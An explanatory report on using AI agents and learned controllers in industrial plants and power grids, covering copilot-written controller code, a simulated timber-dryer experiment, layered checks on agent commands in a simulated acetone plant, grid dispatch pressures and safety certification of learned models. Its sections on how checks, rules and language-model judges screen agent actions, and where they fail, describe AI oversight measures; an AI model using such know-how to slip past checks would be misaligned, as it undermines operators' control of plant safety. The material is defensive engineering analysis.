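A product's description may not match what a plant has connected. Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports on a survey of all kinds of industrial AI by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. In 26% of operational deployments, the AI could write data or commands to control systems, and in another 26% the respondents weren't sure whether it could. The uncertainty is understandable, because one company often supplies the AI, another hosts it and a third makes the control equipment, and according to the survey's report, none of them documents whether the combination can send commands.

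### Code as an indirect route to control

A copilot with no connection to any equipment can still affect how it behaves by writing the program that a controller runs. Suppose an engineer asks for code that starts a pump when a tank is more than 70% full and stops it when the level falls below 30%. A correct version, in a common language for industrial controllers, is

```
IF level > 70 THEN
    pump := TRUE;
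ELSIF level < 30 THEN
    pump := FALSE;
END_IF;
```

The copilot might instead produce a shorter version:

```
pump := level > 70;
```

Both programs run the pump at 80% and stop it at 20%, so a quick test at those two levels shows no fault. But the short version stops the pump as soon as the level drops to 70%. Water keeps flowing in, so the level rises slightly and the pump starts again. It may switch on and off every few seconds until the motor overheats.

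Several checks can catch this mistake before the code reaches the plant. An engineer reads the program and compiles it, though the compiler accepts both versions because both are valid code. Static-analysis tools look for known bad patterns without running the program. A simulation of the tank, with water flowing in and out, quickly exposes the fault. The engineer can then load the program onto a real controller with the pump's power disconnected, and later run the pump under supervision. The plant's interlocks remain in place, but an interlock on a high tank level wouldn't stop a pump from switching too often.

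An agent can also influence control through settings. If an engineer accepts new tuning values from an agent that monitors control loops, every later movement of the valve depends on that advice, even though the agent never sent a command and may no longer be running.

Code does have one safety advantage over an agent that issues live commands. Engineers can test a program for as long as they like before accepting it, and the controller then runs that same program every time. With a live agent, a person or another system has to check each command.

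*Assistance to Autonomy*, a 2026 review of research on software agents, supports the idea that testing matters more than the ability to write code. It finds the most mature use in testing, deployment and maintenance, where people can run the output and see whether it works. Agents that draw up requirements or design whole systems are still almost entirely academic prototypes.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) reports interviews with 16 practitioners at 12 companies about their use of AI in software development. The researchers rated each company from 0 to 5 by the most advanced practice it used in production. Seven companies were at level 1, where AI assists individual developers. Four were at level 2, where agents do limited tasks such as code review or fault analysis. One was at level 3, with several agents working together in cloud software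 for its clients. None had agents that built complete software or maintained it on their own.

Alvanakis Apostolou and colleagues found four recurring barriers:

- Companies keep knowledge in many separate places, and there is often more of it than a model can use at once.
- Models perform poorly on proprietary languages, hardware tools and company protocols, which are rare in their training data.
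- Their output varies from run to run, and tests can't fully show that it does what the developer intended.
- Confidentiality rules keep data on the premises, which often means using a smaller and less capable local model.

All four are likely to affect controller code too, since plants have their own equipment, naming schemes and old documents. One company in the study avoided AI-written embedded code, the kind that runs inside devices, because it was too hard to review and debug. Two participants said that for complex or niche tasks it was "faster to write code from scratch" than to check the AI's code. A company under safety regulation required two people to evaluate each code review. *Agentic Pipelines in Embedded Software Engineering* (2026) reports a similar concern that outputs may differ between runs or model versions.

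Despite the barriers, agents that reviewed code at one level 2 company reportedly cut the time to resolve a bug from days or weeks to hours. The participants were more familiar with AI than average because the researchers recruited them through professional networks, so other companies may be further behind. TechTarget cites what appears to be the same study in an article about factories, but the interviews were about writing software and offer no direct evidence on agents that run equipment.

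### The timber-dryer experiment

RISE, a Swedish research institute, tested whether AI agents could watch over an industrial process, the electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen reported in November 2026. In a simulated sawmill, the agents monitored a timber dryer, diagnosed faults and requested actions within preset limits. When RISE made a humidity sensor drift gradually from the true value, none of the models detected the drift. The simulated timber was damaged and no alarm went off.

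A control loop can hide sensor drift. Suppose a controller keeps the air in a timber dryer at 70% humidity by opening vents when the air gets too damp, and the sensor starts to read too high, by one more percentage point each day. After ten days the screen still shows 70%, but the air is at 60% because the controller has opened the vents further to hold the reading steady. The timber dries too fast and cracks. The signs of drift are vents that are open wider than usual and boards that lose weight too quickly.

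Elektroniktidningen doesn't say whether the RISE agents could see any such evidence. If they had the vent positions or a second sensor and didn't use them, they failed at a task that a good operator could do. If they had only the drifting reading, no model could have succeeded. The article also names no models, gives no figures for the number of runs, the size of the drift or the damage, and mentions no comparison with a human operator or a conventional fault detector. The result is a useful warning about one kind of fault, but it can't be used to estimate how often agents miss faults.

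Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, thinks an agent's tools largely determine how well it works, by limiting what it can see, and how dangerous it is, by limiting what it can do. RISE is working on ways to label industrial data with what each sensor measures, its location, its unit and which values are reasonable. A reading of 50 degrees is normal in a timber dryer but could mean a serious fault in a cooling system. Such labels would help an agent tell these cases apart, but they would do less to reveal a drifting sensor, whose readings can stay within the reasonable range while becoming steadily less accurate.

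The experiment belongs to a larger project on connecting industrial control systems to modern IT. Vinnova, the Swedish innovation agency, is funding the project with 11.8 million kronor until April 2029, and the plan includes pilots in real industrial settings (Vinnova, *Operational Technology for Reliable Interoperability*, 2026).

### Checking an agent's action before it reaches the plant

Other researchers have tried to make agents safer by having one part of the system propose an action and another decide whether to carry it out. In *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), software detects a fault and a language-model agent plans a recovery, using a database that links each piece of equipment to its functions, limits and known faults. Another agent turns the plan into commands, and a simulator predicts their effect. Fixed rules then check the commands against interlocks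 and operating limits. If the commands fail, the agents get the reasons and try again. If they find nothing acceptable in time, a separate safety system takes over. Vyas and colleagues tested the design only in simulation, on a batch mixer and a chemical reactor.

Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), two members of the same team, later compared ways of checking the agents' actions in *OperAItor*. They simulated a plant that makes about four tonnes of acetone an hour, with 8 ordinary control loops, 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions that the agents could not bypass. They ran 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as a failed pump. In some runs, the only check was whether the plant could execute the command. In others, a second language model judged the action, a simulation predicted its consequences, or fixed rules tested whether the agent had evidence and permission for it. The last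 set-up combined the rules with a prediction of the consequences.

| Set-up | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
|---|---|
| No agent | 18 |
| GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, with checks | 5 to 8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, no checks | 13 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fixed rules | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, language-model judge | 15 |

With checks, the three stronger models recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the $399,000 that the faults would otherwise have cost, using prices that Vyas and Mercangöz assumed. For the weakest model, fixed rules prevented six stops, while there were two more stops with the language-model judge than with no checks. A difference of two in 20 could be chance, but the judge clearly didn't protect against stops as the rules did. These are all small models, so the results don't show how the best current ones would perform.

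Some of the remaining stops were beyond the reach of any single action. When a condenser loses cooling, for example, the most vapour it can turn back into liquid is

F = U A u η (T − T_w) / λ

where u is the opening of the cooling-water valve, η is the condenser's effectiveness, T − T_w is the temperature difference between the vapour and the water, and U, A and λ are fixed properties of the equipment and the liquid. Suppose the valve is normally 60% open, which is just enough, and a fault cuts η from 1 to 0.4. Opening the valve fully gives 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, only two-thirds of the original 0.6. Pressure keeps rising until someone also reduces the vapour or a safety function stops the plant. Vyas and Mercangöz found four cooling-loss scenarios in which none of the single actions they evaluated would have worked. The best result, five stops, was close to that limit.

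Vyas and Mercangöz's agents did so much better than those at RISE partly because they didn't have to detect faults. A conventional statistical method, principal component analysis, did that by learning how measurements normally vary together and flagging combinations that don't fit. In a timber dryer, one such combination might be normal humidity with unusually open vents. The simulation used for checking was also an exact copy of the simulated plant, an advantage that no real plant can offer.

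Michael Hoffman, who wrote the SANS report, recommends simpler checks between the controller and any AI that sends set points to a working plant, according to Help Net Security. The checks should reject values outside the equipment's limits, restrict how fast values can change, flag anything unusual and require a person's approval for changes that affect safety. But they cover only the commands, and in the dryer example every command could be within limits while the humidity reading was false.

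### How language models and RL controllers fail

An RL controller usually chooses from a fixed set of actions, so it can't name a pump that doesn't exist. Its mistakes come mainly from gaps in its training. If the condenser never lost cooling in the training simulator, the controller may keep choosing actions that worked when cooling was available. It also can't read a maintenance log entry about repairs to the water supply.

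A language model can read the note and may suggest a sensible response to a fault nobody had planned for. But it can also attribute a fault to the wrong equipment, produce a false value or give a different answer when asked again, and its wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. A numerical limit will block an impossible valve setting but won't detect that the agent has chosen the wrong valve, so the checks also have to cover the choice of equipment and the reasons for acting.

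Language-model agents and RL controllers also receive information differently. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes agents that receive a continuous process as a series of text snapshots. Snapshots make the state of the plant easier for a language model to reason about, but the model can miss a slow change unless the software includes enough history. Bad sensors can also mislead an RL controller, though BCOOLER learned to work around a chiller's faulty thermometer because it could compare the readings with those from another thermometer.

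Language models can sometimes act as the controller. Vyas and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which a language model adjusted a building's heating and cooling using current readings and a few examples of past decisions. It performed about as well as an RL controller. Buildings, like data-centre cooling plants, can tolerate a delay while the model produces an answer. In the acetone plant, Vyas and Mercangöz had the ordinary control loops make the fast adjustments while the language model decided how to respond to the fault.

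## Pressures toward letting AI act directly

Most industrial AI gives advice that a person has to carry out. Advocates of letting AI act directly usually argue that renewable power requires more and faster decisions, that advice loses much of its value when staff follow it late or only sometimes, or that experienced operators are becoming scarce. Any of these could justify automation, but they justify AI control only if conventional automation handles the problem badly, and there is much less evidence of that.

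### More and smaller decisions

Wind and solar output changes with the weather, so control rooms have to correct their plans more often. They also have to instruct more units, because a battery or small generator delivers far less power than a large power station. In *Positive progress on skip rates and next steps*, Craig Dyke of the National Energy System Operator (NESO), which balances Britain's grid, reports more than 200,000 balancing actions in June 2026, an average of about one every 13 seconds. Slides from NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum* (2026) show that the volume of these actions more than doubled in a decade and rose by 17% between 2023–24 and 2024–25.

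Control-room engineers used to favour large batteries because they were easier to instruct in the time available, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Great Britain's battery fleet dispatching 47% more energy*. In December 2023 the operator, National Grid ESO (now NESO), introduced bulk dispatch, which sends instructions to many small units in one step, and said this would relieve the control room's workload. After a relaunch of the system, Modo Energy, a market-data company, found that the number of battery instructions had doubled but the energy delivered had risen by only 8%. The size of a battery no longer affected how often engineers used it.

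These figures support the claim that smaller units mean more decisions, but NESO responded with conventional software. The software searches for a good set of instructions within each unit's known limits. In another version, an engineer selects units from a price list and the software creates and sends the instructions. A person still makes the decision, and the process does not require machine learning.

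An outside review commissioned by NESO in 2025 warned that complexity "will soon exceed un-aided human cognitive capacity". The resulting AI projects are modest and include common data standards, language models for searching text, and software that fills in reports. None would give AI control of a power station or battery.

Large new loads are a weaker argument for faster decisions. A Power Magazine article cites an International Energy Agency forecast that data centres will use about 945 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than double their present consumption. Steady demand on that scale requires more generation and more power lines, but not necessarily faster decisions. Faster decisions become necessary if a data centre suddenly disconnects or its consumption swings quickly. AI that only advises operators can help with predictable swings. *AI for the Grid*, from the US think tank CSIS,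 describes AI forecasts of demand minutes to hours ahead.

The Tony Blair Institute says slow coordination also costs money, reporting that Britain curtailed about 8.3 TWh of wind power in 2024 and spent about £2.7 billion on balancing in 2024–25. But a large share of that spending comes from constraints, mostly lines without room for more power. Faster decisions can let operators run existing lines closer to their limits, though they don't add new ones. RTE already runs its lines this way by cutting generation automatically, but those cuts follow fixed rules.

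### How long a person has

After a fault, the time available depends on how hard it hits the remaining equipment. Suppose two lines run side by side and one fails, so that the current in the other jumps. The conductor heats up gradually, and its temperature after t minutes is roughly

T(t) = T_f − (T_f − T₀) e^(−t/τ)

where T₀ is the temperature before the fault, T_f is the temperature it would eventually reach, and τ is a time constant. The time until it reaches a limit T_max is therefore

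t = τ ln[ (T_f − T₀) / (T_f − T_max) ]

Every number in this example is assumed. The air is at 25°C, the line starts at 60°C, its temperature limit is 75°C and τ is 12 minutes. The difference between the line's temperature and the air's rises with the square of the current. An operator takes one minute to notice the alarm and read the AI's advice, three to check the advice in a simulation, and two to send the command and wait for the equipment to respond, for a total of six minutes.

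| Jump in current | Final temperature if nobody acts | Time to reach the limit | Margin after a six-minute response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80°C | 17 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 40% | 94°C | 7 minutes | 1 minute |
| 75% | 132°C | 3 minutes | 3 minutes too late |

Better advice helps most in the middle case. If a clear explanation cuts the check from three minutes to one, the margin grows from one minute to three. It isn't enough in the last case, where even skipping the check would leave no time to spare. The number of problems matters too. If two lines overload by 40% at once and one operator deals with them in turn, the second response comes after 12 minutes, five minutes too late.

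Some failures happen too fast for a person to respond. On April 28, 2025, Spain lost more than 2.5 gigawatts of generation in about 78 seconds, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, before the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed. Rising voltage caused the blackout. Generators disconnected to avoid damage, but many of them had been absorbing reactive power, which flows back and forth on the grid without doing useful work. Without them, the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected.

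Spain had shunt reactors that could have helped. These coils lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power, but operators had to decide to connect them and then switch them by hand. The expert panel that investigated the blackout recommended controlling the reactors automatically. A rule that connects a reactor when the voltage passes a threshold would do this without machine learning. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators, says the panel's recommendations rely on solutions that can already be deployed with existing technology.

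The blackout also supports a better argument for AI, which is that fixed rules cover only what engineers foresee. Automatic emergency schemes in both countries disconnected customers as designed but couldn't stop the collapse, because their designers had prepared for falling frequency rather than a rapid rise in voltage. A learned controller might respond sensibly to something new, but it is most reliable in conditions like those in its training data, and ENTSO-E calls this blackout the first of its kind. The panel recommended updating the emergency schemes to cover voltage.

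A better controller also could not have made up for missing equipment and data. The panel's simulations showed that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Grid operators had little ability to monitor or control rooftop solar systems smaller than one megawatt, many of which disconnected as the voltage rose.

According to the energy supplier EDF, automatic services already manage the first 60 seconds after a sudden loss of supply in Britain. The control room then calls on slower reserves to replace them.

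### What partly followed advice is worth

The financial argument is simpler: advice saves nothing until someone carries it out, and Google's data-centre operators found that too much work. If staff follow a share p of the recommendations after a delay d, and each one stays useful for a time h, the share of the possible saving that they capture is roughly

p × (1 − d/h)

In a hypothetical example, a plant could save £200,000 a year if every AI recommendation took effect at once. Each recommendation is useful for 15 minutes, so a three-minute delay loses a fifth of its value. If operators follow 60% of the recommendations, each after three minutes, the plant gets 48% of the possible savings (60% of 80%), or £96,000 a year. Letting the AI act directly could add up to £104,000 a year, minus the cost of making the system safe and maintaining it.

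If each recommendation stays useful for an eight-hour shift, a three-minute delay loses less than 1% of its value. With only one change to make per shift, operators might follow 95% of the recommendations. Advice then captures about £189,000, and letting the AI act directly adds only £11,000. The case for direct action therefore depends heavily on how often the best settings change. On the distillation column at Yokkaichi, operators had been adjusting the valves every 15 minutes.

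The formula gives every recommendation equal value, so it probably understates the value of advice. Good operators may ignore changes that save very little and rightly reject wrong advice. The trials at Google, Yokkaichi and Fadhili have produced no published comparison of closed-loop control with advice that operators follow only part of the time. Data from the British grid provide a rough substitute, because NESO measures how often its control room passes over a cheaper option.

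Suppose the control room needs 5 megawatt-hours and ranks one-megawatt-hour offers from lowest to highest price. If it accepts the first, second, fifth, sixth and ninth, it has skipped two of the five cheapest, a skip rate of 40%. Britain's overall rate fell from 43% in January 2025 to 32% in December. For batteries alone, ESS News' *Lower skip rates for UK battery storage but NESO plans further reform* (2026) gives 38% for the first half of 2026, down from 49% a year earlier.

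With a skip rate near one-third, NESO's *Dispatch Transparency Forum Q&A Document* estimates that skips cost £2.9 million a month. That is about £35 million a year, or 1.3% of the £2.7 billion spent on balancing. The offers that engineers accept instead may cost only slightly more. NESO thinks its estimate is probably too high, because it ignores the value of saving a battery's energy for later. When its analysts assumed that each battery could charge and discharge only once a day, the estimate fell by about 25%.

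The £2.9 million also covers only about 3,800 of the 22,600 gigawatt-hours that the control room accepted, and excludes most actions taken because a line was full. An engineer may need a particular unit for reserve, so a skip isn't always a rejected recommendation.

However, human judgement does not appear to be the main cause of skips. NESO's *Skip Rate RCA Outcomes* reports that individual operators' decisions had a weak effect and the dispatch software's advice had a moderate one. The way NESO divides units into zones had a strong effect, because engineers may accept an expensive unit in one zone while a cheaper one goes unused in another.

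The zones exist partly to keep engineers' workload manageable, so human limits raise costs, though mostly not through bad judgement. An AI that followed the same zone-by-zone advice perfectly would still incur these costs. Optimising the whole country at once would reduce them, and this doesn't require machine learning because the software already has the units' prices and limits. NESO credits the recent fall in skip rates to better dispatch software and to a tool that only advises engineers on which units to use next.

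### Operator shortages and the Yggdrasil field

Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, writes in Power Magazine that experienced operators are retiring faster than they can pass on their expertise. He gives no figures for retirements, vacancies or training times. His claim is plausible, but he doesn't show how large the shortage is or whether better pay would end it.

Even a severe shortage of operators has several possible remedies. Keeping one post staffed around the clock takes about five people, because a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works perhaps 35 of them. A company with three sites and two operators on duty at each has six posts to fill and needs about 29 people. If it can use remote operation and ordinary automation to run all three sites from one control room with three operators on duty, it needs about 14. Employers can also hire more people. In 2025 NESO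 dealt with the growing number of batteries partly by adding a round-the-clock post for an engineer who dispatches them.

NESO's study of skips found only a weak relationship between skips and an operator's total experience, though the relationship was moderate for people who appeared in the data for fewer shifts. The evidence is limited, but routine dispatch may depend less on long experience than Koch's argument implies. The study wasn't about emergencies, where an operator who has seen a similar fault before could matter much more.

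The Norwegian oil company Aker BP is building Yggdrasil, a development that shows how far a site can reduce its staff before AI takes control. It lies more than 150 kilometres off the coast of Norway and holds an estimated 800 million barrels of oil equivalent. Production is planned to start in 2027, and operators will run the three platforms from an onshore control room in Stavanger. Two platforms will normally have nobody on board, and Aker BP hopes to leave the third, Hugin A, empty for periods.

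Koch, whose company supplies the control systems, describes an advisory role for AI. It will flag unusual readings, rank the tasks that need attention and draft shift plans that account for equipment status and safety limits, while people keep the final authority. He gives safety and flexibility as the reasons for having fewer people offshore, and doesn't say that Aker BP was unable to recruit. So Yggdrasil is good evidence that a company can plan for nearly empty platforms without AI control, but weak evidence that labour shortages lead to AI control.

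The long-term goal is a "one-button start-up" of a platform, which means bringing pumps, compressors and wells into service in a strict order while pressures change from day to day. Conventional sequence control can do much of this without AI. It opens a valve, waits until the pressure reaches a set value, starts the compressor, and stops if a reading is wrong. Koch himself argues that a process plant can't tolerate software that gives a slightly different answer each time, and he wants AI to work with fixed control logic.

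A system that learns might help when a start-up goes wrong in a way the start-up sequence doesn't cover. An onshore operator can't walk over to look at a pump, and sending a technician may require a helicopter flight of hundreds of kilometres. But a mistake can lose up to a week of production, so AI control of the start-up also carries a high risk. AI control also needs its own specialists, so introducing it could replace one staff shortage with another.

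### A cold week in Europe

RAND, a US research organisation, has used simulations to study the benefits of AI on the grid and one of its risks. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) examined the benefits by modelling one very cold week on the European grid. It compared a version without AI to versions in which particular AI applications were widely used.

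The most effective application was load reduction, which automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings. It more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10%. Load shifting moves consumption to cheaper hours, for example by delaying a washing machine until evening. It had little effect on prices but improved reserves and smoothed sharp changes in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines, which turns some of them slightly so that their wakes miss the turbines behind, saved almost nothing.

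A made-up example makes these results less surprising. Suppose a grid can supply 100 gigawatts and demand is 95, leaving 5 in reserve. Cutting demand by 6% lowers it to 89.3 and more than doubles the reserve, to 10.7. If wind farms supply 20 gigawatts and better control adds 1% to their output, the grid gains only 0.2. A small cut in demand can greatly increase a thin reserve, which is why the result for one cold week doesn't apply to a mild one or to a year's bills.

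Van Soest and colleagues assumed the effect of each application in their model, so their study estimates the value of lower demand to a strained grid, not how much AI can reduce demand. Better insulation that lowered demand by the same amount would give the same result, and a timer can delay a washing machine without AI. The case for machine learning is stronger in large buildings, where Luo and colleagues measured savings over well-tuned rules.

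The researchers also caution that their approach may have missed benefits from AI used by grid companies, and that combining applications doesn't improve every measure of energy security. The applications that worked act inside customers' buildings, where a single mistake can leave an office cold. The risk to the grid grows if many buildings use the same software and the same error occurs in all of them at once.

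### What happens when many operators have AI

The working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025) simulates what happens as AI spreads among companies that share a grid. Some of these companies generate power, and others, called aggregators, manage consumption for groups of customers. Each tries to improve its own finances but pays a heavy penalty if total generation and consumption don't match.

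At each step the simulation picks one company at random, and that company chooses an action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T u(a)) / Σ_b exp(T u(b))

where u(a) is its payoff from the action. A high T makes the best action much more likely, but poor actions always keep a small chance. Companies without AI could consider only actions close to what they were already doing, while those with AI could consider every possible action. Separate tests gave the AI companies more frequent turns, fewer communication failures or a higher T. Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 steps for each setting, with between one and 12 AI-enabled companies of each type.

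With few AI-enabled companies, the grid's total score climbed towards its best level of close to zero. With more such companies, it climbed faster, but a growing number of simulations then fell to a stable and much worse state, with a score of about −4.5 million. Only the wider choice of actions caused these falls, not faster decisions, better communications or more accurate choices.

Rare mistakes explain this. Suppose every company can normally change its output by 5 megawatts (MW) per turn. If one makes a bad 5 MW move, the next can cancel it. A company free to make any change might choose a bad move of 100 MW. Its neighbours would then need 20 good moves to correct it, and another company may make a mistake in the meantime. Companies with limited options acted as a buffer. RAND's own summary of the research gives a different explanation, that companies without AI struggled to make sense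 of the others' unexpected moves, but the simulation doesn't model that kind of confusion.

"AI" in the simulation also means only that a company has a longer list of options. AI-enabled companies follow the same decision rule as the others and don't learn. Tapia and colleagues adapted an earlier model in which every company had the full list, and their reproduction of that model fell into the same bad state. Conventional software with equally wide authority could therefore cause the same problem, so the simulation is better evidence about limits on authority than about machine learning.

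Limits can also worsen performance. When the researchers restricted every company to small moves, the grid was stable but its score settled at about −970,000. With a few unrestricted companies among many restricted ones, the average was about −15,000. Mixing restricted and unrestricted companies worked best, but the paper is inconsistent about whether the best mix had three or six unrestricted companies of each type, so it doesn't establish a safe number for a real grid.

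The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model's results, and they note that other decision rules might behave differently. Their simulation also leaves out overloaded lines and cascading failures, which grid operators fear most. They recommend having humans oversee AI, limiting what it may do, or using it where a mistake can't do disproportionate harm.

The two RAND studies are compatible. One estimates the value of lower demand when the automation works, and the other examines what happens when many companies can make large changes independently. Neither compares a learned controller with a conventional one doing the same job.

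### When automation has to learn

A learned controller is worth considering when engineers can't write a good enough rule or model and the same decision recurs often enough to supply data. Some of the common pressures toward letting AI act directly meet these conditions much better than others.

| Pressure | Conventional response | Case for a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Many small units | Bulk instructions and optimisation across the whole grid | Weak, because the software already has prices and limits |
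| Faults too fast for people | Automatic switching and emergency schemes | Weak, because serious faults are rare and training data scarce |
| Operator shortages | Remote operation, sequence control, hiring and better pay | Moderate, for skilled tasks that engineers have failed to automate |
| Advice followed late or in part | Rules or MPC that send their own set points | Strongest where good settings change often and the plant is hard to model |

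The column at Yokkaichi fits the last two rows, and chiller plants fit the last one.

Owners can separate the benefit of automation from the benefit of learning by first letting a conventional controller act on the same equipment. If advice saves 5%, conventional closed-loop control 9% and a learned controller 12%, then removing the manual step adds 4 percentage points and learning adds 3. The trials by Luo and colleagues came closest to measuring the gain from learning, since both of their controllers acted without approval, but the conventional one used fixed rules rather than model predictive control.

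## Standards and certification for AI that acts on equipment

An owner who wants to use a learned controller must show that the plant will stay safe with it. Engineers do this mainly with functional-safety standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the general one, IEC 61508. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants such as refineries and chemical works, and IEC (2026) issued the full series as a set in June. Neither standard prohibits AI from moving a valve, but both make it very hard to rely on a learned model to prevent accidents, so owners usually rely on conventional equipment for that.

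According to *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a guide from the consultancy Gofore, no EU directive lists IEC 61508 as a harmonised standard, so following it doesn't automatically count as complying with EU law. Companies still use it widely, and outside bodies such as Germany's TÜV organisations often assess their products against it. A supplier that fails such an assessment has no certificate to show its customers, though it hasn't necessarily broken any law.

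### What an assessor asks for

For an interlock that shuts off the feed to a distillation column when the liquid level gets too high, an engineer might specify that the feed valve must close within five seconds of the level passing 80% and stay closed until someone resets the interlock. A programmer writes logic for each part of that requirement, and a tester writes tests for each. The assessor can then trace the hazard to the requirement, the requirement to the code, and the code to the test results.

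BSI's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope of the next software part of IEC 61508. This part would require companies to specify the safety functions, use graded measures against faults, meet requirements for their programming and testing tools, and follow set procedures when they modify the software.

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report, explains in detail why learned models fit this process badly. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems*, in 2024.

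Machine-learning controllers are difficult to certify, first because training data and a reward largely replace the written specification. A designer can reward a controller for keeping the level steady and using little steam, but nobody writes down what it should do when the feed turns cold while a sensor responds slowly. An assessor then has no written requirement for that situation to check the controller's behaviour against.

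A neural network's design is also hard to trace. Engineers normally give each hazard its own protection and test that protection separately. If they add simulated cooling failures to a model's training data, they can't identify which part of the network handles cooling failures, and the new data may change how the model behaves during start-up. Neural networks are also harder to test. Tests just below and just above 80% reveal a lot about the simple interlock, but a neural network has no such visible boundary, so good behaviour at two points is weak evidence about the points between them.

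Assessors also expect to know about every change. After a change to conventional safety software, engineers identify the affected functions and retest them. Retraining a model, however, may alter all its parameters at once. Freezing the model avoids this, but according to TR 5469, even a replacement sensor with a different voltage offset can produce readings unlike those in the model's training data.

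One way around these problems is for engineers to study what a learned model does and rewrite the useful part as ordinary software, which they can certify in the usual way. For example, if a controller saves steam by opening a valve early when the air cools, a short rule might capture most of the benefit. The method is less useful where the benefit comes from hundreds of small adjustments that nobody can summarise.

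Language models are even harder to certify. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an instruction in a prompt is not an enforceable limit, and that training a model to produce plausible text does not by itself make it obey physical constraints. The paper also objects to random variation in the output and favours generative models that always produce the same result from the same starting point. That would make failures easier to reproduce, but it wouldn't supply the missing specification. As TR 5469 points out, a fully deterministic model can still be unpredictable in practice, because it may meet far more situations than anyone can test.

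### How many hours without a failure

Assessors also want evidence that dangerous failures are rare. For hardware, engineers can estimate a failure rate from large numbers of similar parts. Software doesn't wear out, so IEC 61508 mostly relies on a disciplined development process instead of a measured rate. Learned models don't fit that process well, so their owners may prefer to cite years of trouble-free operation.

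Suppose a controller has a constant rate of λ dangerous failures per hour. The chance that it runs for T hours without one is e^(−λT). The 95% upper bound is the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/T ≈ 3/T

The ENEOS controller's four years of routine use come to about 35,000 hours. If it had no dangerous failures in that time, the upper bound on its dangerous failure rate is 3/35,000, or about 9 per 100,000 hours. For a safety function that works continuously, even the lowest safety integrity level (SIL) requires fewer than 1 per 100,000 hours.

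| Level | Dangerous failures per hour must stay below | Failure-free hours needed | Time for one controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 34 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 34,000 years |

The ENEOS controller's true failure rate may be far below its upper bound, but four years on one column is too short to show it. A single failure would raise the bound to about 4.7/T, and reaching the SIL 1 figure would then take some 474,000 hours, or 54 years.

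The calculation assumes that the failure rate is constant, that the controller and the plant stay the same, and that the recorded hours are a fair sample of future conditions. It also assumes that the controller ran without interruption and that someone would have noticed any dangerous failure. That last assumption can easily be wrong, because if an operator or an interlock corrects a bad action before anything happens, the record shows no failure. The owner should count those cases as failures of the controller.

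Updates weaken the evidence further. If a strict assessor restarted the count of operating hours for every new version, a model retrained each night would never collect more than 24 hours, and the upper bound on its failure rate would be about 12% per hour. That is too harsh when consecutive versions are nearly identical, but the engineers would have to justify how much of the old record still applies. Pooling records would help, since ten identical controllers could collect 300,000 hours in about three and a half years, as long as their plants were similar enough for one site's record to count at another.

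Most interlocks in process plants act only occasionally, so engineers grade them by the chance of failure each time the plant needs them. For these interlocks, SIL 1 means failing less than one time in 10. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 29 successes in a row, while SIL 2 would take 299 and SIL 3 would take 2,995. Even 29 would be hard to collect, because a well-run column may need its high-level interlock only once in several years.

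Simulation can supply those cases, though engineers then have to validate the simulator as well. According to TR 5469, they can calculate a statistical limit on a model's error only if the test data resemble real operation closely enough. TR 5469 also suggests that test data include rare but serious events more often than they occur, in proportion to their risk. IEC says the next edition of IEC 61508 will revise the annex on "proven in use" evidence, adding explanations and examples. Better guidance could help owners use operating records, but it can't shorten the 300,000 hours.

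### The rules that standards bodies are writing

TR 5469 proposes classifying AI first by how close it is to a safety function. The examples here apply this classification to the column.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes decisions within a safety system | Decides when to shut off the feed |
| A2 | Works within a safety system without making its decisions | Checks the interlock's sensor for faults |
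| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that decides automatically | Writes the shut-off logic |
| B2 | Helps with development, with no automated decision by the function | Suggests test cases for a warning display |
| C | Has an indirect effect on a safety function | Moves the outlet valve, which affects how often the interlock must act |
| D | Has no effect on a safety function, because of separation and limits | Forecasts steam demand on an isolated computer |

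A second scale grades the technology in three classes. Engineers can develop and review Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and nobody yet knows a sufficient set of methods for Class III. One product can contain several classes, because the code that runs a neural network may belong to Class I while the trained network belongs to Class II or III.

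At level D, any class is acceptable under existing standards. From A1 to C, Class II needs additional requirements and Class III has no known route to approval. A model may keep learning in service only at level D. These limits affect closed-loop AI control because a controller that moves the outlet valve is at level C unless its owner can show that it doesn't affect the interlock's function. But the classification is only an example in a technical report and isn't binding.

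The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and IEC are turning this work into requirements in a specification called TS 22440. BSI, the British standards body, says the project is needed because existing general standards don't comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes the technology hard for industry to adopt. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, lists planned requirements for AI inside safety functions, AI as a tool for designing those functions, and conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control. The last category is the most relevant to plants like Yokkaichi.

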